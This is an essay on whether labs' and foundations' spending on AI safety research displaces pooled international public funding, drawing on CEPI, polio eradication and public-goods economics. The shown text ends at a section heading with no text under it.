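# Whether private spending on AI safety takes the place of international public funding

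## Who pays for AI safety research, and what a pooled public fund would be

AI safety research is work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended ("alignment"), testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour ("evaluations"), and limiting the harm they could do. A mathematician who tries to prove that a training method cannot reward deception is doing AI safety research, and so is a biologist who asks a new model for help with a pathogen to find out how useful its answers are.

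Frontier developers, foundations and governments pay for AI safety research. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They are usually called "labs", and the best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They employ their own safety teams and give some money to outsiders. Foundations make grants to nonprofits and universities. Governments run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, though some now use "security" or another word in place of "safety" in their names.

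Governments have pooled little money for AI safety research, perhaps because they see no need to when companies and wealthy donors already pay for it. They did pool money for vaccines against epidemic diseases, which had too few paying customers to attract developers. If this explanation is right, private spending on AI safety displaces public money, but if it is wrong, labs and foundations are paying for work that governments would have left unfunded anyway.

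### How a pooled fund works

Much safety research is what economists call a public good, meaning that people who did not pay for it can benefit from it without using it up. A published method for detecting when a model is lying helps every lab and every country, including those that contributed nothing. Everyone therefore has some reason to wait for somebody else to pay. A government can get around this problem within its own country through taxes, but nobody can tax countries, so governments that want shared research have to agree to pay for it.

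A pooled fund holds money from several governments, and sometimes private donors, and spends it under shared rules. The governments agree on a purpose and on who will make the decisions. Each pledges a sum, which it either chooses itself or calculates with a formula based on something like national income. Pledges often cover several years, because a research team can hardly hire people with funding that may stop after a year. A host organisation collects the payments. A board with expert advisers picks the projects and pays for them in stages, and the contributors review the results before deciding whether to renew their funding.

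The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an example of a pooled fund. It launched in 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway and two charities, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. CEPI paid developers for early work on vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever and Nipah virus. No government had to pay alone for a vaccine that might fail or that another country might need first.

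AI safety has a small private fund of this sort, the AI Safety Fund. It was created in late 2023 and holds a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum is an industry body. Its founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) contributed to the fund, as did philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum lists no government among the backers.

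### What foundations, labs and governments pay

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing people into the field and training them. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving reports these figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They exclude biosecurity, for which it had made more than $150 million in grants so far in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

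Very large single grants account for much of that growth. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be deceptive, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does mathematical and experimental work on alignment. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Resolution, which had existed only since June 2026, announced the grant in early July.

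Only $108 million of that $160 million grant is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need, according to Resolution's announcement. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start. It confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, a pace that public budgets rarely match. Money no longer holds Coefficient back, and it names its staff's time as the main limit.

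The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer and much newer to this kind of giving. It had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that was equity in OpenAI or rights to its shares. The foundation made about $41 million in grants for 2025. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States, so very little can have gone to safety research that year.

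The OpenAI Foundation's plans for 2026 were much larger. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and community programmes. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), this includes the first spending towards an older pledge of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, so adding the two figures would count some money twice. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million of it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

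How much of this reaches AI safety research is hard to tell. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, wrote in 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme's four parts are defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* does not break down the $130 million by part. The programme is broad, he explains, because the foundation now regards alignment as one part of a larger problem, whereas OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving it.

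Labs' safety spending is harder to measure than foundations' because so much of it goes to salaries and computing time inside the company. In one announcement, OpenAI describes itself as investing "heavily" in alignment and safety research without giving a figure, but reports a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for independent research. Such gifts are probably a poor guide to a lab's internal spending. As an illustration, a company with 200 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year would spend $200 million annually before paying for any computing, which is more than Coefficient committed to the field in 2024.

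Better accounts would not fully remove the difficulty. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon is doing safety work, but is also finishing a product that the company means to sell. A single training run can likewise serve both a safety experiment and a commercial release. Two labs doing much the same work could therefore report very different safety budgets if one counts all such work as safety and the other counts only research with no commercial use.

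The clearest figures for government spending are the initial funding for national AI safety institutes. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American institute in its 2024 budget, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own in 2024. These figures are two or three years old and do not show what the institutes spend today. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and Japan's institute sits inside a government agency for information technology, so any figure for either depends on how one divides a larger budget.

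All these bodies may be small for their task. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes the British, American and EU bodies as small teams that must subcontract or rely on outside experts to meet even their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help close such gaps. Founders Pledge has an interest in describing the need as pressing, since it recommends donations to meet it. Still, the grants are an example of private money supporting a public function rather than replacing it.

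| Payer | Amount | Year | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, without biosecurity | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Expected commitments for the full year, same scope | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | 2026 | Commitments approved over eight months, all programmes; several hundred million paid | 凤凰网 |
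| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | 2026 | AI resilience grants not yet final, including biosecurity and work on young people | Zaremba |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | No end date | Pledge for curing diseases and AI resilience together | Taylor |
| Labs and charities | Over $10 million | Since 2023 | AI Safety Fund, total size | Frontier Model Forum |
| OpenAI (the company) | $7.5 million | 2026 | One grant to outside researchers; no internal spending | OpenAI |
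| United Kingdom | £100 million | 2023 | Founding sum for the taskforce | British government |
| United States | Up to $10 million | 2024 | Founding sum for the institute | US Congress |
| Canada | C$50 million | From 2024 | Founding sum, spread over five years | Canadian government |

### Why the totals mislead

Comparing the total of the private rows with the total of the public rows can mislead, because the figures cover different purposes, periods and stages of spending. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work on diseases and AI, with no end date. It has approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. The commitments include about $130 million for AI resilience, of which an unknown part is for making AI models safe. The $25 billion pledge is therefore not comparable with Canada's C$50 million, which is a five-year budget for one institute.

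Some of the foundation's billion has nothing to do with safety research. It includes $50 million that the foundation gave in October 2026 to 163 nonprofits that offer community services, arts programmes and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Coefficient accounts for biosecurity separately, while the OpenAI Foundation includes it in AI resilience, so adding the two foundations' AI figures together counts pandemic defence for only one of them.

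Grants that run for several years also distort annual totals. If Coefficient records Epoch AI's $68 million in the year of the decision, as the word "commitment" suggests, the total for 2026 is too high and the totals for the next two years will be too low. Part of Resolution's $160 million may never arrive.

The same dollar can also be counted more than once. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund among the principal supporters. Schmidt Sciences also backs the AI Safety Fund, so its money can reach FAR.AI both directly and through the fund. Adding what the funders gave to what FAR.AI received would count each of those dollars at least twice. Resolution will pass on a little of its grant to other researchers,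 which can also lead to double counting. Private money can also be counted as public. The Alignment Project's £27 million, a total given in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, includes money from its partners, OpenAI among them.

These traps matter because people use the totals in political arguments. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years studying what she regards as an AI doom industry, traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured, as Fortune (2025) reported. Her count included groups that campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, so it covered more than research. Pledges can also go unpaid, as happened when Bankman-Fried's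 cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 before his charitable fund had paid everything it had pledged.

The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, and European governments about $3.7 billion into contracts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Those totals cover AI of every kind, from defence software to hospital tools, and don't show how much went to safety. But they make it harder for governments that pay little into shared safety research to argue that they can't afford to fund AI. Britain alone committed $454.4 million to AI contracts in 2024.

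### The hypothesis in four steps

The idea that private spending keeps governments from pooling money depends on four linked claims, any of which could be false.

1. *Private spending on AI safety research is large.* Coefficient's billion is large next to the founding sums of the institutes. It is small next to the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, of which it would be about a third of one per cent. And size alone may not matter. If private funders pay for one sort of research and governments would have paid for another, the step fails however big the sums are.

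2. *Governments take that spending into account.* Officials have to know about the money and let it weigh in their decisions. Timing is awkward for this step. Britain fixed its £100 million in 2023, and Coefficient's commitments passed $350 million a year only in 2025. A grant from August 2026 cannot explain a decision taken three years earlier, although the labs already had safety teams by then and ministers knew it.

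3. *Governments contribute less as a result.* Economists call this crowding out, and "displacement" is a plainer word for it. Suppose a government wants to see $300 million of research done and a foundation turns up with $100 million. Under full displacement the government pays $200 million and the total does not change. It might equally pay the $300 million it had planned, or pay more because the foundation's grants have trained people worth hiring, which is crowding in. A low public contribution is no proof of displacement, since rivalry between states or doubt about the risks could produce it with no private donor in sight.

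4. *Epidemic vaccines differed because no market paid for them.* A vaccine for a disease that flares up now and then in poor countries has few customers, so companies stayed away and governments stepped in. Labs, by contrast, sell their models, and some of their customers will pay for a system that behaves. The contrast fails if customers pay only for the safety they can notice. It also fails if governments pooled money for vaccines mainly for some other reason, and there is an obvious candidate: Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa in the three years before CEPI began.

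## The view that labs and foundations already meet the need

The simplest argument against a pooled fund for AI safety research is that it would duplicate work that labs and foundations already do, and make taxpayers pay for research that some of the world's richest companies can afford.

The argument is roughly that labs have models, computing power and staff that outsiders lack, that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it, that foundations move faster than treaty bodies, and that a safety method has to be invented only once. No official, legislator, company leader or economist seems to have made the whole case. This version combines the views of people who each hold part of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

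### What labs have that outsiders lack

A researcher inside a lab can study a model months before its release, examine its internal workings, change its training and rerun the experiment on thousands of chips. An outside researcher usually gets access to the finished model, and often can see only its outputs.

Unlike knowledge, chips and skilled people are also scarce. When one group uses them, less is left for everyone else, even if the resulting research is free to all, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. If a pooled public fund hired fifty alignment researchers away from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the number of people working in the field might not increase.

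*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that the two companies made a related argument about standards in September 2026. They said fast-changing industry practice could deal with cybersecurity risks, but they also wanted government oversight.

But a lab with the means to do safety research can use them for something else. Its chips can serve customers, build stronger models or make models safer, but each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. The economist Li Gan models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), starting with a lab that puts 50 per cent of its computing into stronger models, 45 per cent into customers and 5 per cent into safety. These shares are assumptions, since labs don't publish such a breakdown. To double the safety share, the lab must take five percentage points from its customers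 or from its work on stronger models.

Gan also cites one lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, such a lab would hurt its customers less by slowing its work on stronger AI models than by cutting their service. A company in a race will find it hard to slow that work. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders said the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

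Labs' promises have not been reliable either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024.

Each lab has privileged access only to its own models. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter labs from testing one another's systems or sharing computing for safety work. A public body that could examine every lab's models would therefore know things that no single lab knows.

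The labs' advantage matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Blomquist and colleagues list some tasks that researchers can separate from building stronger models, such as testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They think it is much harder to separate alignment research, or research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Labs have a strong claim to be the best place for these two kinds of research, a weaker claim for testing protocols, and almost none for a mathematical proof that needs no unreleased model.

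### Should those who create the risk pay?

Labs should pay for AI safety research, since they build the models and earn money from them. In the same way, a factory that pollutes a river should pay to clean it up, because otherwise the towns downstream subsidise its profits.

Versions of this idea appeal to politicians in both US parties. According to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks AI companies, not the government, must answer for any catastrophe. Republican Senator Josh Hawley wants to make the companies liable for whatever their systems do. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues have introduced a bill to tax developers on their revenue or on the amount of text their models process, whichever tax is higher (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026).

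Many experts also hold developers responsible, though not developers alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, which include governments, regulators and standards organisations. It judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Blomquist and colleagues worry that if everyone starts calling AI safety a global public good, the few companies and states with real power over it may feel less responsible, which supports the case against a pooled fund.

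Most of these people, however, are talking about damage or lost jobs, not research budgets. Casar's bill would spend its revenue on creating jobs in fields such as housing and child care. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund that leading AI companies would pay into, but Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes the fund's main purposes as job programmes and energy infrastructure.

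The principle that labs should pay also leaves open who should spend the money, so it is a good argument against using general taxation but a poor one against a public fund. Governments could tax the labs, which create the risk, and put the proceeds into a pooled fund, with the public choosing the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of a tax on AI chips for this purpose. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that governments auction permits for computing and use some of the revenue to help emerging economies audit AI.

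Leaving the matter to the courts has a different problem, which is that a lab cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the danger for less than that. But the lab's own expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 billion on such a precaution.

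Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". An article in Lawfare proposes making all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot cover, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety work. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Neither scheme would provide money for victims if the whole industry were bankrupt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supports liability, argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that some of its advocates wrongly treat it as a reason not to regulate.

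Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending would be enough, starting from the value that people place on avoiding death. He estimates that removing a 1 per cent risk of dying is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over twenty years, that value could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, if the spending reduced the risk enough. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified, even with no weight on future generations.

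One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are well under a hundredth of that. Labs' internal spending would narrow the gap by an unknown amount, but it would have to be enormous to close it. Jones's sum is a loose test because it covers anything that lowers the risk, not only research. Still, without far better figures from the labs, it is hard to accept that private money already meets the need.

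### Speed and unpopular ideas

Coefficient Giving settled Resolution's grant in six weeks, about as long as a treaty body would probably need to agree on an agenda. Foundations also don't need votes, so they can fund work that sounds foolish to most people. Coefficient, under its earlier name, funded research on aligning advanced AI years before any government had an AI safety institute.

Polio is an older example. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett recalls that the March of Dimes, an American private foundation, paid for research on both main polio vaccines. Because it could afford to back both approaches, it did not have to choose between Jonas Salk's vaccine, made from killed virus, and Albert Sabin's, made from live but weakened virus.

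Public bodies can also act quickly. CEPI announced funding for three coronavirus vaccine projects on 23 January 2020, within two weeks of the publication of the virus's genome. It could do this because it already existed and had money to spend. Most of the delay in a pooled fund comes from setting it up, which is a reason to start early.

Testing is another area where private efforts may be slower. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, notes that there are only about five frontier labs. It suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a market of private assessors that somebody would first have to build. The government team would still need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

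Foundations therefore have the greatest advantage at the start, when an idea is strange and a small group needs money quickly. Their advantage is much less clear for work that must continue for decades.

### When one good effort is enough

Economists distinguish public goods by how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out the main patterns. With a "best-shot" good, only the largest effort counts. With an additive good, every effort adds to the total. With a "weakest-link" good, the smallest effort sets the result for everyone. For example, a town's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch of its sea wall.

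The table shows what three hypothetical funders achieve together when their efforts are 10, 6 and 2, and what happens if the smallest funder triples its effort.

| Pattern | Result of 10, 6 and 2 | Result if the 2 becomes 6 | Part of AI safety that may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | 10 | 10 | Inventing a new way to verify a model's behaviour |
| Additive | 18 | 22 | Searching models for flaws, if each tester finds different ones |
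| Weakest-link | 2 | 6 | Getting every developer to use basic safeguards |

If safety research is best-shot, the contributions of 6 and 2 added nothing, and a government that could not outdo the leading lab would be right to spend nothing. Of the arguments for leaving research to private funders, this one comes closest to explaining why private spending might keep governments out, although it doesn't show that any official has reasoned this way.

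However, Hirshleifer also found that voluntary contributors fall further short of the ideal amount with best-shot goods than with additive ones, because everyone hopes that somebody else will make the one effort that counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who contributed in turn and found that free riding was worst in the best-shot games. A government may therefore be right that its own small contribution would be useless, while the world still ends up with too little research.

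According to Barrett's chapter, a party will act alone only if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The United States met this condition for polio vaccines. But suppose a safety method costs $400 million to develop and is worth $150 million to each of four governments. Together they would gain $600 million, yet none of them would pay for it alone. Governments have solved this problem before by pooling money, as they did for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded under a 1953 treaty. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book on similar questions, *Why Cooperate?*, notes that such goods tend to be undersupplied without coordination even when a single country could afford them.

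The table also assumes that everyone knows in advance whose effort will be best, which nobody does in research. If ten teams try different approaches and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Funding only one team would cut that to 10 per cent, even though the other nine may look wasteful afterwards. Funding more teams helps less if they all share the same mistaken assumption, which is a reason to want funders who think differently and not just more money from the same ones.

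The polio vaccines also show how a problem can change after an invention. Two good vaccines were enough for the world, but eradication requires every country to stop the disease, because an outbreak anywhere can spread. The same was true of smallpox. Eradicating it took about $100 million in outside help over roughly a decade and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". Poor countries where smallpox persisted paid about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders.

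AI safety probably divides in a similar way. Blomquist and colleagues class breakthroughs in verification and robustness (a model's ability to withstand unusual or hostile inputs) as best-shot, and basic safeguards and monitoring as weakest-link. One lab can invent a reliable test for deception, but the test protects nobody from a rival that refuses to run it because it delays a release. The comparison with disease is inexact, since a careless developer is less dangerous with a weak model than with a frontier one, but it is close enough to explain why the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wants federal minimum standards for every developer the law covers, willing or not. Such standards need legal force more than research money, so a government could accept this argument about adoption and still leave invention to labs and foundations.

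## The view that governments must pay whatever private funders do

Economists would expect companies to underfund invention more than any other part of safety work. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 explained that companies spend too little on research in general because they gain only part of what it is worth to the world. People who want governments to fund AI safety together use this argument. They add that a generous foundation does not solve the problem, because the foundation then decides which research the world gets.

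### Why companies spend too little on research

Suppose a lab discovers a reliable way to tell when a model is lying. Sharing the method costs almost nothing, so the world gains most if everybody has it for free. But the lab earns nothing if it gives the method away, and some models go untested if it charges or keeps the method secret. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, saw no way for the market to solve this, because the best price for spreading knowledge is zero, which brings in no money for research.

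Selling the method would be difficult in any case. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. Even a failed sale tells the would-be buyer roughly what the seller has found, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Patents help only a little, because using an invention tends to reveal how it works and employees take what they know to their next job.

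Arrow also thought that companies would avoid research because it often fails, although a large corporation with many small projects could insure itself. That describes today's biggest labs fairly well, so risk is probably the weakest part of his case for AI. It matters more that the benefits of research leak to others, especially in basic research, which is useful mainly to other researchers. Nelson's 1959 paper favoured universities and public laboratories for such work because they are more likely to publish what they find, as Nelson (2006) recalls in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. Nelson later put more weight on a related point, that technology advances fastest when many people try competing ideas, and whoever owns a key finding can shut the others out.

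In a 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. A developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only some of the benefit, so the market may supply too little safety. Governments wait for one another to pay, and they may also fear that a rival will fund offensive AI while they fund safety. But Blomquist and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and they also worry that if safety is called a public good, companies may expect to have to share their discoveries and so invest less.

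None of this establishes how large the shortfall is. Frazier (2024) says in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that research into AI's risks has little commercial value for companies in a hurry to release products. But in his history of car safety, American insurers developed crash tests because they realised that safer cars would mean fewer claims, and regulators used the findings to write better laws. Private funders can evidently pay for research into risk when they bear the losses. However, the insurers started only after the dangers of cars had become obvious, and waiting that long would be risky with AI, whose first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

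### A project that nobody would pay for alone

A hypothetical safety project costs 10 and produces benefits worth 50. The lab that could carry it out would gain 4 of the 50, perhaps because customers would trust its models more, and ten countries would gain 4.6 each. The table shows each party's net gain or loss, depending on who pays.

| Who pays | Lab | Each country that pays | Each country that doesn't |
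|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | −6 | | 4.6 |
| One country | 4 | −5.4 | 4.6 |
| Two countries, 5 each | 4 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| Three countries, 3.33 each | 4 | 1.27 | 4.6 |
| Ten countries, 1 each | 4 | 3.6 | |
| A foundation | 4 | | 4.6 |

Neither the lab nor any single country will pay for the project alone, even though it would make the world 40 better off. If the ten countries each pay 1, each gains 3.6.

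Such an agreement is fragile. One country could leave, let the other nine pay 1.11 each, and gain 4.6 instead of 3.6. Others could follow until only three remained. None of those three would want to leave, because the other two would then lose money on the project and drop it, and the country that left would get nothing. A pooled fund may therefore need only a few committed governments to start. CEPI, the vaccine fund, began with three governments and two charities.

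If a foundation pays the whole 10, the project goes ahead and every country gains 4.6 for nothing, which is better for each of them than the pooled fund. But the foundation chooses the project. A second project might also cost 10 but be worth 7.6 to each country, and the foundation might still prefer the first because its founder worries more about the risk it addresses. The countries could pay for the second project themselves, at 1 each, and gain 6.6 apiece, in which case the foundation's preference would do no harm. But if they conclude from the first grant that AI safety is already taken care of, they lose the better project. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these the governments would do.

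### What advocates want governments to fund together

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offers the closest thing to a detailed plan. It describes an "AI Safety Project" patterned on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, and would get access to labs' models through agreements. It would recruit leading researchers, including people who do not work on safety now, to study models' reliability and dangerous capabilities, develop training methods that reduce bad behaviour, and work out how companies can release models safely.

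Ho and colleagues expect that the American and British governments, the labs and civil society groups would start the project, and that more countries would join later so that developers around the world would recognise and use the research. Ho and colleagues give no budget. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the idea did not come only from people who distrust the labs.

They are also unsure that it would work. The project might pull safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see how developers build new models, although joint appointments could reduce this problem. Labs might refuse access for fear that somebody would copy their models. But much of the research needs only limited access. Researchers can develop tests through the same interface that customers use. To study a model's inner workings, they need its weights, the numbers that training produces,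 but the weights of an older model may be enough.

A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed a far more ambitious plan when they met in Venice in September 2024. Their statement, whose three main recommendations Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls for a series of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". States, philanthropists and companies would contribute, and the funds would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. A third of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 would be about $95 billion, roughly 200 times CEPI's founding sum, though by no means all of that investment pays for research.

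Besides basic safety research, the funds would pay for ways to check claims about an AI system without exposing its secrets. A government could then confirm a developer's test results, and perhaps one day another government's compliance with a treaty. Of everything in the proposals, this may be the best candidate for public money, because governments are the main customers for treaty verification and a lab has little to gain from inventing it.

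Frazier also wants states to pool money because, he argues, data, computing power and experts are too scarce for most countries to assemble alone. However, he thinks a copy of CERN for AI is unlikely to succeed, because CERN came out of an unusual history. He prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which periodically brings scientists together to assess what they know. That would be much cheaper, but it would leave most of the gap unfilled, because a panel can't assess studies until somebody has paid for them. One recent IPCC assessment drew on some 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues, who point out that research on the risks of advanced AI is thin by comparison.

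The British-led Alignment Project is a small step towards joint funding, since Canada's AI safety institute is a partner. But it has no laboratory or staff comparable to those Ho and colleagues describe.

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that donors start the institution before governments are ready. One or more philanthropists would give tens of millions of dollars, which Harris and Deb estimate would be enough for 50 to 60 experts to work in one place for three years. The United Nations could then take over the institution. They call it "interim" because they think such a body needs a democratic mandate in the long run. Deb works for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he is making the case for his own sector.

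The institution's staff would mostly help governments write compatible laws and agree on standards, and would do little technical safety research. The gift would pay for little beyond these staff. If it were $30 million, it would provide about $167,000 per person per year for 60 people over three years, with nothing left for rent or computing.

Harris and Deb's main precedent is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. They also cite the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019, second only to the American government. But the Gates Foundation had been giving to the WHO since 1998, so donors who mean to fill a gap for three years may still be filling it twenty years later.

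Some private funders accept part of the argument for public institutions. Zaremba writes for the OpenAI Foundation that AI companies put substantial resources into the safety of their models, but that the world also needs independent institutions to evaluate the models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. He compares AI with electricity, which became safe through independent testing laboratories, a shared electrical code and other protections, while public investment brought power to places that the market had not served. But he does not say that governments should pay. The foundation could fund the independent institutions itself, in which case it would also choose them.

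### Would governments do any better?

The case for public money starts by comparing companies with an ideal, but governments fall short of that ideal too. Demsetz made this objection to Arrow in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Private companies may spend too little on research, but that alone doesn't show whether governments would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches one skater and then gives the prize to the other. Officials also avoid risks. Demsetz gave the example of the American postal service, which politicians hesitated to improve because layoffs might follow and lose them votes.

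Arrow had conceded some of this, citing the economist Charles Hitch, who found that governments shy away from risky research and centralise it too much. He wanted the money to make up the shortfall to come from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", and a foundation fits that description. To show that governments must pay, advocates therefore have to show both that labs spend too little and that foundations have too little money, may not keep giving it, or spend it on the wrong projects.

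Nelson reached a similar view by a different argument. By 2006 he thought it simplistic to explain public support for university research as a response to market failure, because that shows only that markets work badly. A better case for a public fund would rest on what it would do well, such as publishing all its findings or paying for verification methods that no lab needs.

Public agencies can choose badly. In a comment that accompanies Arrow's paper, Hitch describes how the US military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and the best one won a production contract. Later the Air Force chose between drawings and paid for development. Companies promised too much, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic bids, and once it picked a winner, competition ended. A safety fund that awarded large grants based on ambitious proposals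 could make the same mistake. Paying in stages and funding rival teams at first would reduce the danger.

Each of the ten countries pays 1 for a benefit of 4.6, so they come out ahead as long as a little more than one project in five succeeds. Most of the projects could fail and the countries would still gain, although the real ratio of benefits to costs might be far lower. But if a foundation would have paid for the same project anyway, the countries gain almost nothing by funding it, however good the project is. A pooled fund is therefore worth most when it pays for projects that foundations don't want to fund.

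Public research has a mixed record. Terence Kealey, a biochemist, argues against public funding of science. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his work, accepts part of his case. But it also cites enormous returns from public research in American agriculture, and notes that drug companies develop nearly all modern medicines with private money but rely heavily on publicly funded science. These are mostly successes of national programmes, so they are better evidence that governments can fund useful research than that ten of them can do it together.

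Governments can also withdraw research funding. In the first year of Donald Trump's second term, his administration terminated or froze more than 7,800 research grants, as Burrows reports in *Reverse Sputnik*. The cuts sped up a trend that began in the 1980s, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can America Win the New Race for Scientific Leadership?* (2025). A researcher with a three-year foundation grant may well feel more secure than one who depends on Congress.

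Pooling offers some protection against this, but only if no contributor pays too large a share. If ten countries pay 1 each and one leaves, the other nine can keep the project going by each paying 0.11 more. If a country that pays half the total leaves, the others would have to double their payments.

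## The view that governments stay out for other reasons

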